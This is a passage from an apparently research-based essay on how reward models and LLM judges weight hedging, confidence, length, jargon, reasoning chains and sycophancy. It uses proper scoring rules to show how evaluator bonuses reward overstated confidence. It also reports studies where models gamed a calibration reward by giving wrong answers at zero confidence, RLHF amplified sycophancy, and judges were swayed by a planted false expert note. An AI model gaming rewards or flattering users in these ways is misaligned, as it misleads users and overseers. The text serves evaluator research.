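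A stronger defence is that in ordinary text, people and models probably hedge more when they are wrong, so a reward model that learned this would be right to give hedges some weight. Fein and colleagues attached the same hedge to right and wrong answers alike, so it had no validity in their test. But even in ordinary text, that tendency can't easily justify a weight large enough to cancel the content of the answer. It also can't explain the preference for plain wrong answers over hedged wrong ones, at least on questions where the reward model could tell that the answer was wrong.

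The reward models handled explicit confidence labels somewhat better. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each correct answer, recorded which label earned the highest score, and correlated that label with whether the model had picked out the correct answer on its own. The correlation was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, 0.18 for Skywork-Qwen-8B and zero for DeBERTa. So although Skywork-Llama-8B heavily penalized "I'm not entirely sure", its scoring of the labels did vary with whether it could identify the correct answer. This resembles the difference Gaertig and Simmons found between people's responses to self-doubt and to stated odds, but a single hedging phrase is weak evidence for the comparison.

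### LLM judges and the tone of an answer

LLM judges often have a reference answer to compare with, but tone can still affect their verdicts. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found this with a new benchmark in which judges, given the reference answer, marked answers to trivia-style questions as correct or incorrect. The researchers added either hedges such as "I'm not sure" or strong phrases such as "very confidently", and checked that this left the content unchanged.

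When Llama-3-8B-Instruct judged 1,000 answers written by GPT-4, hedging in the answers lowered its accuracy from about 87% to 54%. The model accepted 95% of the correct answers when they were stated plainly and 48% when they were hedged. It also rejected more of the wrong answers when they were hedged (87%, up from 47%), so it apparently treated expressed doubt as a sign of error. On the same answers, the accuracy of the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct fell only from about 91% to 89%.

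Confident phrases did not help an answer either. Llama-3-8B-Instruct accepted 90% of the correct answers that contained one, five points fewer than when the answers were worded plainly. Most of the five judges in the study favored plain wording most, confident phrases second and hedges least. "Bias towards confidence" is therefore a loose description, because these judges also penalized expressions of confidence, though less than hedges.

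Human judges on the same benchmark followed correctness and paid little attention to wording, whereas human raters in preference data disfavour uncertainty. This may be because the judges were deciding whether an answer was correct, on tasks where that was clear, while people who compare chatbot answers usually say which one they like better. Tone probably has more influence when correctness is hard to establish, which is also when developers most need a rater.

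All of those judges are now old, and the gap between the small and the large Llama suggests that today's models would do well with a reference answer. Without one, an assertive tone can still have a large effect on a language model. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) tested a model that answered questions after reading a note arguing for a wrong answer. Without the note, the model made errors 0.9% of the time. An assertive note raised the error rate by 16 percentage points more than a hedged one did, and by 27 points more if the note also gave a false rationale. Attributing the note to an authority, such as a professor of the subject, had a similar effect (10 and 25 points). The experiment covers only one model, which was answering questions and not grading them. Still, a judge also reads claims phrased by someone else, and bad answers often present a false rationale in an assertive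 tone.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests judges more directly, using questions that invite common misconceptions. The wrong answer is always phrased definitively ("It is definitively established that ...") and the correct one is always hedged. This works well for checking whether tone can mislead a judge, but poorly for finding how much weight tone should get, because a judge that always chose the more hesitant answer would get a perfect score.

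### When overstatement pays

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability $p$ and reports $c$. The expected Brier score is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = p(1-p) + (p-c)^2$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains even for an honest forecaster. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when $c = p$.

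Properness is easy to lose. If the score were the unsquared distance between the report and the outcome, which looks just as sensible, a forecaster who believed 70% would expect a loss of 0.42 from reporting 70% and only 0.30 from reporting 100%. Forecasters would therefore learn to round up to certainty.

An evaluator who rewards a confident tone can undermine a proper scoring rule in the same way. Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to the budget passing on time. Under a squared-error rule, reporting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while reporting 1.0 gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. The difference is 0.09, so if the rater or reward model adds a bonus of more than 0.09 for an unhedged prediction, overstating confidence gives a better expected score.

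In general, a bonus for certainty changes how a belief of $p$ is stated only if it exceeds $(1-p)^2$. This threshold is 0.25 at a belief of 0.5, but only 0.01 at 0.9. A small preference for certainty is therefore enough to turn every "very likely" into "will", but not to change an honest report of even odds.

Any bonus that grows with stated confidence, however small, encourages a model to overstate its confidence. If the evaluator adds $b \times c$ to the reward, where $c$ is the model's stated confidence and $p$ is its actual confidence, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting $c = p + b/2$, capped at 1. With $b = 0.2$, a model that is 70% confident does best by reporting 80%.

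These bonuses are in units of the Brier score, but reward models have their own scales, so one can't get a bonus directly from the results of Fein and colleagues. The relevant comparison is between how much a developer's total reward rises when a model drops its hedge and how much it falls when the model is wrong.

The Brier score also rewards honesty only in the stated probability. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, notes that a model can report perfectly calibrated probabilities and still write every answer in the same assured voice. In DeVilling's example, a user asks when the steam engine was invented, and a model with 60% confidence in its answer names an inventor and a year without qualification. A reader who sees only that sentence can't tell that the model was unsure. DeVilling argues that training on human preferences produces this style because raters punish admissions of doubt.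 The essay has no data on this, but the results on reward models fit it. If a developer scores the probability with a proper scoring rule and the prose with a reward model, the model could easily end up reporting an honest 70% under a paragraph that says "will".

### Training models to state their confidence

When answers can be checked, developers can reward calibration directly. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared ways of doing this. Their models answered a question and stated a confidence from 0 to 100. They trained Qwen 2.5 (3B) on two sets of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, and on two versions of the reading task HotpotQA, the original and one with some of the necessary source texts removed.

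The simplest reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the stated confidence $c$. Another, Brier-1, subtracted the Brier score from this, so a correct answer earned $1-(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one $-c^2$. The table compares the two rewards. Calibration bias is accuracy minus average stated confidence, so a negative value means overconfidence.

| Dataset | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, Brier-1 | Bias, correctness only | Bias, Brier-1 |
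|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath | 67.4% | 66.8% | −0.317 | −0.024 |
| DeepMath-103K | 42.4% | 40.6% | −0.568 | 0.008 |
| HotpotQA | 65.7% | 65.0% | −0.335 | −0.123 |
| HotpotQA, modified | 42.0% | 41.7% | −0.547 | −0.061 |

Of the eight reward functions in the main comparison, rewarding correctness alone left the model most overconfident. Its stated confidence on BigMath averaged 99%. Training with Brier-1 instead lowered that average to 69%, close to the model's accuracy, and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Brier-1 also made the model's confidence more informative. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence 82% of the time after Brier-1, compared with 53% after training on correctness alone (counting ties as half).

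The correctness reward neither rewards nor penalizes overconfidence. Before this training, the model stated an average confidence of 95% but was right only 25% of the time, and the reward gave it no incentive to lower that figure. A reward model that penalizes hedging is worse in principle, because it pushes stated confidence up.

Good average calibration can hide overconfidence on hard problems and underconfidence on easy ones. On the hardest third of BigMath, the Brier-1 model was right 31% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 50%. On the easiest third, it was right 95% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 86%. Its confidence was lower on the hard problems, but the drop was smaller than the drop in accuracy.

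Developers can't reward calibration alone. When Tan and colleagues used the Brier score without any reward for correctness, accuracy on BigMath fell to 0.01% because the model learned to give wrong answers with zero confidence, which is perfectly calibrated. An answer with a 70% chance of being right, stated with 70% confidence, has an expected Brier penalty of 0.21, while an answer that is certainly wrong, stated with zero confidence, has a penalty of zero.

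A reward for correctness removes this temptation only if it is large enough. If the Brier penalty has a weight of $k$, an honest model expects a reward of

$$p - k\,p(1-p)$$

With $k$ = 1 this is $p^2$, which is never negative, so trying scores at least as well on average as giving up. With $k$ = 2 it is negative whenever $p$ is below one half, and the model does better by answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues saw this happen on the modified HotpotQA. When only correctness was rewarded, accuracy was 63% on the easy questions and 21% on the hard ones. With the doubled penalty, it was 53% and 10%. The same reward did no visible harm on BigMath, but on DeepMath-103K accuracy fell to almost zero.

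Two other small models, Qwen 3 (4B) and Gemma 4 (E2B), showed a similar pattern of calibration biases, except in one run where Qwen 3 often failed to follow the required format. All three models are far smaller than the ones most people use, and Tan and colleagues switched off extended reasoning where a model had it.

The method also needs a way to decide which answers are correct. A program can check mathematics, and a forecast can be checked against the outcome, which may take months to arrive. If a developer uses an evaluator instead, a proper scoring rule will teach the model to predict the evaluator's verdict. Suppose a model writes answers in a confident tone, and the evaluator accepts 90% of them although only 70% are true. The model then gets its best expected score by writing in that tone and reporting 90% confidence.

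## How language models acting as judges weight features of reasoning

Developers often use LLM judges where they once used human raters. Like people, these judges can detect an informative feature and still give it the wrong weight.

### Identifying a feature and acting on it

Zhang and colleagues tested for this by asking models which of two conflicting sources had the better record, and by swapping the records to see whether the models' choices changed accordingly. In each of the 300 core scenarios, one source's earlier reports were right seven times out of eight and the other's four times out of eight. They measured the record's influence as the resulting shift in the model's choices, in percentage points.

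On a question with two possible answers, a source that is right half the time is no more reliable than guessing at random. If nothing else favours either report, the better source's report has about a 7/8 chance of being right. The influence should therefore be 100 points for a model that always picks the more likely answer.

The benchmark uses similar matched versions for other features: whether reports rest on separate observations or all trace back to one, which of two events happened later, and which report comes first in the text.

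| Model | Identifies the better record | Influence of record | Independent observations | Later event | Text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 | −0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 | −8.2 |

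(Influences are in percentage points. A negative figure for text order means that the model favours the report it reads last.)

All six models could identify the better record almost perfectly, but its influence on their choices ranged from none to completely reversing them. Occasional failures to identify the better record can't explain the low figures. When Zhang and colleagues looked only at scenarios where Qwen3.5-27B had identified it in both versions, the influence was still only 0.7 points.

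These differences nearly vanish when the question has a checkable answer. All six models answered correctly at least 96% of the time when given a trusted record that settled the question. They would therefore score about equally on a benchmark of checkable questions, although they weigh conflicting evidence very differently. The differences matter because judges are most useful on questions that nobody can check.

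A weight measured in one setting may also not hold in another. Whether observations were independent had almost no influence on GPT-6 Sol in the scenarios above, but it had an influence of 42.3 points in a simpler set where two speakers passed on either the same observation or separate ones.

When a feature has little influence on a model's judgments, changing the prompt can sometimes increase it. Restating the relevant facts just before the question raised the influence of the record on Qwen3.5-27B from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Presenting the facts in a structured list with a rule for weighing them raised it to 64.4. The record's influence on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B never exceeded 1 point under any of these treatments, though the same rule made that model more sensitive to whether observations were independent.

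The scenarios are artificial, and the features describe sources rather than prose. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) comes closer to ordinary judging. Two LLM judges rated summaries on four criteria, and the researchers trained probes on a few dozen signals inside each judge to predict experts' ratings. The probes predicted those ratings better than the judges' own scores did in seven of eight cases. On fluency, the judges' scores correlated negatively with the experts' ratings, while the probes' predictions correlated positively. Because the probes were trained on expert ratings, the result shows only that the judges contained useful information that their scores didn't reflect.

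Sometimes a judge's written reasoning shows that it has misweighted the evidence. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave judges tools to check an AI agent's work, such as access to the database it had changed. They then added a false note saying that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. Every judge they tested reversed some correct verdicts because of the note. The two Claude judges usually checked the work, stated the right conclusion and then followed the note. The note also led to the correction of some mistaken verdicts, and an expert's opinion deserves some weight, but that opinion shouldn't outweigh a direct check.

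### When the judge can read the reasoning

A chain of reasoning might help a judge spot errors or make a wrong answer more convincing. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested this in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* with 500 questions from each of four datasets: Natural Questions (single facts), HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts), GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH-500 (competition mathematics). One model generated a chain of reasoning and a short answer to each question. A judge with no reference answer then indicated whether it was certain that the answer was correct, once from the answer alone and once with the chain.

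When Qwen3-8B wrote the answers to Natural Questions, only 23% were right. The table shows how often five of the ten judges accepted the wrong answers and the right ones. (Tu and colleagues report errors as shares of all answers, converted here to shares of the wrong and right ones.)

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, no chain | Wrong answers accepted, with chain | Right answers accepted, no chain | Right answers accepted, with chain |
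|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 84% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 89% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 91% | 56% |

The two weaker judges accepted nearly everything once they saw a chain. Their verdicts then said little about whether an answer was right.

Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges use the reasoning more selectively and can sometimes find errors in it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts were correct 84% of the time with the chain, up from 76% without it. But most of the answers were wrong, so any judge that became stricter would have become more accurate. Claude also rejected many more right answers with the chain. If half of the answers had been right, its accuracy would have fallen from 81% to 74% at the same acceptance rates. DeepSeek-V3.1's would have risen from 73%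 to 76%, which could be chance. The strong judges were harder to fool than the weak ones, but it's less clear that they learned much from the chains.

On GSM8K, 94% of the answers were right, so a lenient judge could score well by accepting most of them. With the chain, the share of Qwen3-8B's verdicts that were correct rose from 75% to 95%, but the number of wrong answers it accepted also rose, from 12 to 26 out of 30.

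Strong judges did much worse when a stronger model wrote the chains. GPT-4o accepted 17% of wrong answers to Natural Questions when it saw only the answers, and 87% when it also saw chains written by DeepSeek-V3.1. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that share rose from 12% to 63%, while its acceptance of right answers fell from 92% to 78%. Claude could tell right from wrong quite well from the answers alone, but it lost most of that ability when it saw the chains. Tu and colleagues suspect that these chains looked plausible and well structured even when they led to wrong answers.

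They tested part of this explanation by breaking up the flow of Qwen3-8B's chains with four true but irrelevant statements, such as "water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius". When the statements were at the start of each chain, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18%. Since 45% of the answers in this sample were right, it must have rejected more than half of the right ones. When the statements were at the end, the rate fell only to 39%.

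Making the inserted statements false had smaller and less consistent effects. With the most heavily falsified version, Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 61% to 48%, but GPT-4o's rose from 18% to 23%. Judges therefore seem to give a lot of weight to whether a chain is coherent. This is partly reasonable, because a writer who goes off topic may well be confused. In this test, though, the statements were unrelated to the answer, and a judge that ignored them would have been more accurate.

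The judges had to give their verdicts without reasoning first, and most are much less capable than current models. A judge that first worked through the question itself might rely less on how the chain of reasoning looks. Still, the results resemble those of Steyvers and colleagues, whose human participants grew more confident when explanations were longer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

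### Where judges and people disagree

AI judges can also prefer a style of reasoning that experts find unhelpful. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, compared two ways for a language model to analyse collections of documents on machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy. One used a single prompt, and the other led the model through structured steps, such as identifying hidden assumptions, looking for what was missing and arguing against its own findings.

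Judges from three model families all scored the structured analyses higher than the single-prompt ones, by 8 to 32% depending on the judge and the subject. When given no scoring criteria, judges from two families preferred the structured version in 96.2% of comparisons. Four experts who didn't know which version was which disagreed. Two preferred the single-prompt analysis for its concreteness and factual discipline, one preferred the structured analysis for the depth of its inferences, and one saw no meaningful difference.

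Four experts are too few to establish what experts in general prefer, but their split makes it unlikely that experts share the judges' near-unanimous preference for the structured version. The judges gave that version its best marks for bringing out assumptions, but the experts who disliked it thought these assumptions were obvious to anyone in the field. A newcomer might find the same passages useful, so the judges' weight on explicit structure may suit newcomers better than experts.

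*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found a wider gap between LLM judges and human readers, though it studied fiction rather than argument. Seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs of short stories. One story in each pair came from a model trained to reason at length (GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1) and the other from a model without that training (GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3). An ensemble of LLM judges scored every story on five qualities, including empathy and narrative complexity. The ensemble gave the reasoning model's story the higher average in 59 of the 60 pairs. The students gave the reasoning models' stories 55.2% of their overall votes and 58.0% of their votes on the individual qualities.

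Those figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat. Averaging scores can turn a modest but consistent preference into a win in almost every pair, while individual votes also reflect each reader's taste and mood. But the ensemble's preference of 0.41 points on a five-point scale wasn't small, and for the DeepSeek models the ensemble and the readers had opposite preferences. The ensemble chose DeepSeek-R1 in 19 of 20 pairs, while the readers gave it 43% of their votes.

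Before using this ensemble, the researchers tested it on older stories, and its scores correlated at 0.64 with human ratings. Those stories varied much more in quality, which may be why the test didn't reveal the problem. When good and bad stories differ in many ways at once, a judge can do well by rewarding any feature that tends to accompany quality, but it still rewards that feature when two stories are about equally good. For example, the ensemble tended to give higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, although sentence length can't explain its preference for DeepSeek-R1 over DeepSeek-V3, because their sentences were about equally long.

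The readers also did not share a single set of weights for the ensemble to match. Two readers agreed on a vote only 54% of the time on average, barely more than chance. One reader chose the reasoning model in 37% of pairs and another in 80%, and separate regressions for each reader suggest that the readers weighted the five qualities differently. The study shows that the ensemble's preferences differed from the readers', but it does not show that the ensemble was mistaken, because a story has no correct answer.

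LLM judges' preferences sometimes look better than people's. In *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), people submitted their own data and chose between two AI-written analyses, and three LLM judges then compared 500 of these pairs. People chose the analysis with more figures 13.0% more often than the judges did, and the one with more pages 11.3% more often. The judges tended to favour analyses that had used more tools, and in their explanations they emphasised validation, consistent numbers and statistical support. Nobody checked which analyses were sound, but validation seems a better sign of a sound analysis than the number of pages.

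### What a judge's explanation can leave out

The judges in that comparison may not have chosen for the reasons they gave. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, asked GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash to choose between two texts and briefly explain the choice. They used 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They gave each text a label about its date or author, then swapped the two labels and asked again.

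For the everyday questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the other to 1950. With the labels swapped, it chose the same answer 42% of the time. Gemini's figures were 58% and 42%. Labels that attributed one answer to an expert and the other to an unknown source changed GPT-4o's choices by 18 points. Many of the other differences between author labels were 3 to 7 points, which could easily be chance with 100 pairs.

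None of the explanations mentioned a label; they cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness. This is partly understandable, because the prompt for the everyday questions told the judge to consider correctness and clarity and asked only for a brief reason. But anyone inferring the judge's weights from its explanations would have concluded that dates had no weight, although swapping the labels revealed an influence of 30 points. People's reasons for their preferences are often incomplete too, so for either kind of evaluator, changing a feature and measuring the effect on the score is safer than asking for reasons.

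### Why agreement with people does not show correct weights

Researchers usually validate an LLM judge by comparing its scores with human ratings. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns et al., 2025) reports this comparison for Prophet Arena, a benchmark in which language models forecast real events and explain their forecasts. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including the use of sources and the handling of uncertainty. Human raters scored 170 of the explanations with the same rubric. The scores differed by 0.42 points on average, and over 94% of the human ratings were within one point of the judge's.

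A judge can come that close to human raters' scores without telling good explanations from bad ones. Suppose raters give 60% of texts a 4, 30% a 3 and 10% a 5. A judge that gives every text a 4 differs from them by only 0.4 points on average and never by more than one point. Nothing suggests that Prophet Arena's judge did this, but a small average difference can't rule it out. A correlation between the two sets of scores would be more informative.

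An LLM judge's scores can correlate well with human scores and still be inaccurate. In *EuroExec* (2026), a study of executive decisions, an LLM judge correlated with human evaluators better than the evaluators correlated with one another. The study attributes this to the judge's more extreme scores, which were too high for the best models and too low for the worst.

Even a very high correlation with human ratings says little about whether a judge tracks the criterion. If a judge's scores correlate with human ratings at $a$, and the ratings correlate with accuracy at $b$, the judge's own correlation with accuracy can lie anywhere in the range

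$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

The ACE tournament's human ratings correlated at 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts. A judge that correlated at 0.9 with those ratings, an excellent result in most validation studies, could have a correlation with accuracy anywhere from −0.37 to 0.50. If its departures from the ratings were random, that correlation would be 0.06, and the judge would reproduce the raters' excessive weight on length and facts and their neglect of extreme confidence. It could do much better than the raters only if its departures tracked accuracy, but a validation study based on agreement would count each of those departures as an error.

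Comparing scores with outcomes is a more direct test. Yang and colleagues report the judge's average score and the Brier score for eleven models or settings, and the two correlate at −0.87. Lower Brier scores are better, so the models whose explanations the judge rated highly also tended to forecast well. Without the three lowest-scoring models, the correlation is −0.61. These results are encouraging, but they compare whole models. More capable models probably write better explanations and make better forecasts, so a judge could produce this correlation by recognising capable writing. It might still be poor at choosing between two forecasts by the same model, just as the ACE ratings were much better at identifying good forecasters than good forecasts.

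*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) applied the same kind of test to law in a small study of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. It found that the rated quality of a model's legal reasoning carried almost no information about whether its prediction matched the court's decision. Three LLM judges agreed on how to rank the settings the study compared, but the researchers warn against substituting an LLM judge for human evaluation, because the judges' agreement reflected a pattern they shared more than it reflected human judgment.

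Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help, because averaging removes errors that differ from judge to judge but doesn't correct a weight that all of them get wrong. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five LLM judges with three people on questions about culture. On the quality of the answers, agreement between judges and people was 88% as high as agreement among the people. On two more subjective criteria, it was only 58% and 66% as high, although the judges, people and answers were the same.

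## How a reward model learns and enlarges raters' weighting errors

An LLM judge's general training and prompt determine how much weight it gives each feature, whereas a reward model learns many of these weights from raters' choices. If the raters gave length too much weight, the reward model can end up giving it even more.

### From choices to scores

A developer collects prompts with two responses to each, and raters choose the response they prefer. The reward model is usually a language model altered to output a single number, the score $r$, instead of a next word. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links the scores to the choices:

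$$P(\text{raters choose 1 over 2}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

A reward model that gives two responses equal scores predicts that raters will split evenly between them. If one response scores a point higher, the model predicts that raters will choose it 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, 88% of the time.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices raters actually made become as probable as possible. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, write the quantity to minimise as

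$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the chosen response and $y^-$ the rejected one. If the chosen response already scores two points higher, the loss is 0.13 and training changes little. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the two scores towards the raters' order.

### The fit recovers the raters' weights

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a preference as a set of weights on attributes such as factual accuracy, politeness and length. These weights can change with the prompt and the responses. The simplest version keeps the weights fixed and makes the score a weighted sum of features.

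Let $\Delta$ be the list of differences between two responses' features, $w$ the raters' weights and $v$ the reward model's. Raters choose the first response with probability $P = \sigma(w \cdot \Delta)$, and the reward model predicts $q = \sigma(v \cdot \Delta)$. The expected loss on this pair is

$$-P \log q - (1-P)\log(1-q)$$

which is smallest when $q = P$. Setting $v = w$ achieves this on every pair at once, so no other weights can do better. The criterion appears nowhere in the calculation.

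Suppose raters give the number of facts and length a weight of 1 each per standard deviation, although only the number of facts predicts accuracy. One response is two standard deviations longer than the other but has one standard deviation fewer facts. The longer response scores 2 − 1 = 1 higher, so raters choose it 73% of the time and the reward model learns to prefer it, even though the other response is more likely to be accurate. Testing the reward model on new pairs won't reveal the problem if the raters who judged those pairs used the same weights.

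A reward model that fits raters' choices perfectly can still enlarge their error, depending on how a developer uses its scores. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives an example in which a systematic bias raises the chance that raters choose one response over another from 50% to 53%. The fitted score gap is then ln(0.53/0.47) = 0.12. Raters with this bias would still choose the other response 47% of the time, but a developer who always takes the higher-scoring response will never choose it.

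Real preferences for surface features can be almost this weak. Chen and colleagues used the feature weights from people's first ratings in a conversation to predict their later choices between two answers from the same model, and were right for only 54.8% of 17,908 pairs. But a reward model trains on thousands of choices, which can be enough to reveal a tendency that is hard to see in any single one.

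### Why more raters do not help

A rating combines what raters share, including their shared mistakes, with what is peculiar to one rater on one day. If the peculiar parts are independent, averaging $k$ raters divides their variance by $k$ and leaves the shared part alone. The reliability of the average, which is the correlation one would expect with the average of another panel of the same size, is

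$$\frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the typical correlation between two raters. At the 0.33 that Karvetski and colleagues found for pairs of ACE raters, the mean of ten has a reliability of about 0.83, and the mean of a hundred would reach 0.98. Both panels would give length the same excessive weight on average. A high reliability means only that another panel would agree.

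Majority votes can make a shared mistake look stronger. If each rater has a 73% chance of choosing the longer response in the example above, a majority of three raters will choose it 82% of the time. A reward model fitted to the majority votes learns a gap of about 1.5 points instead of 1. The weights on facts and length both grow, but their ratio stays about the same.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a related result for a reward model trained on unlimited data. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and compare responses that agree with it to responses that correct it. For each pair, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response, which are positive when more than half of raters would prefer it. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model scores agreeing responses higher on average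 exactly when these log-odds are positive on average. The same reasoning applies to any feature that a response either has or lacks.

Because the average is taken over log-odds rather than votes, a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, and 1% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because agreeing there would be dangerous. The average log-odds are (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10 ≈ −0.09, so the reward model slightly favours correction on average, even though raters prefer agreement in most pairs.

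Recruiting different kinds of raters might reduce some biases that adding more raters of the same kind would not. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also chooses between the responses, because that person may hold the false belief. Other people are less likely to share it. Changing the raters looks less promising for the bias towards length, since both groups of forecasting raters favoured long rationales despite their different instructions.

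### How a reward model can go beyond its raters

So far, we have assumed that the reward model can measure everything the raters respond to. In practice, it can measure length far more easily than whether a claim is relevant to the question, and this difference alone can lead it to score longer responses higher.

Suppose raters reward only specificity, which correlates with length at 0.6. Suppose also that half of the variation in the reward model's estimate of specificity is error. The estimate then correlates with true specificity at 0.71 and with length at 0.42. A regression that predicts the raters' judgments from the estimate and length gives the estimate a weight of 0.55 and length a weight of 0.37, even though the raters ignored length.

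Length thus gets 40% of the total weight, although the raters gave it none. These are the best available weights for predicting raters' judgments of ordinary texts, because a long text is probably more specific than the noisy estimate suggests. But padding a text raises its score without improving the raters' opinion of it. A reward model relies less on length as a substitute when it better measures what raters care about.

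Fein and colleagues found what looks like an extreme case in DeBERTa, the oldest of the five reward models they tested. They gave the models correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. When both had ordinary lengths (averaging 171 and 184 words), DeBERTa scored the correct one higher no more often than chance. When a language model lengthened the correct solutions to an average of 477 words, DeBERTa scored them higher much more often. It apparently responded to length without being able to judge the mathematics.

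Several newer models did the opposite and became less likely to choose the correct solution after it was lengthened. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. One of these models, Skywork-Llama-8B, still tended to give longer responses higher scores on a general benchmark, with a correlation of 0.27, possibly because the longer responses were better. A developer who looked only at that correlation would conclude that the model rewards length, even though adding words could lower the score.

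The weight a reward model gives to length can also depend on which dataset the developer trains it on. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the preferred responses tended to be more verbose in the Nectar dataset and less verbose in PPE Best-of-K. A reward model trained on Nectar would presumably learn to favor longer responses, and one trained on PPE Best-of-K would learn to favor shorter ones.

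Reward models also acquire weights from sources other than the raters and the dataset. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models trained from different base models, controlling for the source and amount of preference data. The reward models differed systematically in which values they scored more highly, and the differences matched those between the base models. Fein and colleagues also found that scores correlated, positively or negatively, with how typical a response was of a particular language model's writing. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4. More careful raters would not necessarily fix either problem.

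### What people and reward models prefer when one feature changes

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared reward models with people on five features:

- length
- structure, such as numbered lists
- jargon
- sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user
- vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones

Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 questions for each feature. GPT-4o answered each question, then rewrote the answer to strengthen the feature. In the jargon version of an answer about exercise, for example, healthy blood pressure became "hemodynamic homeostasis". GPT-4o then rewrote that version to weaken the feature again. They compared the two rewritten versions because a comparison with the original answer would have mixed the effect of the feature with other changes introduced by rewriting.

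Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the public Skywork preference dataset, scored the resulting counterfactual pairs. Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also chose between the two versions in each pair. The standard was the majority vote of three people. Paid online participants judged all the pairs except those testing vagueness, which the researchers judged themselves because the questions were technical.

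The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. They chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people, and they also chose vague answers much more often than people did. They chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often. The reward models chose the sycophantic version no more often than people, who chose it about half the time, whereas the LLM judges chose it about 75 to 85% of the time.

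The reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases overall and in more than 50% of cases involving jargon. Two evaluators who independently chose the jargon version 47.5% and 20.9% of the time would disagree on about 49% of pairs. The reward models therefore seem to have been no better than chance at predicting which uses of jargon people would accept.

Some of the 39.4% is noise in the human votes. On the length pairs, the winning version received an average of 72% of the votes. Three people flipping coins would average 75%, although these participants could also vote for a tie, which lowers the figure. We can't expect a reward model to match a majority that might easily have gone the other way. But noise would move the human rates towards 50%, so it can't explain why people chose the longer version only a third of the time while the models chose it more than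 half the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how the difference in each feature between two responses correlated with which response won. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for human preferences and +0.36 for the reward models' preferences, so people mildly disliked these features on the whole, while the models clearly rewarded them. Noise can shrink a correlation but doesn't normally reverse its sign.

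### Where the preferences came from

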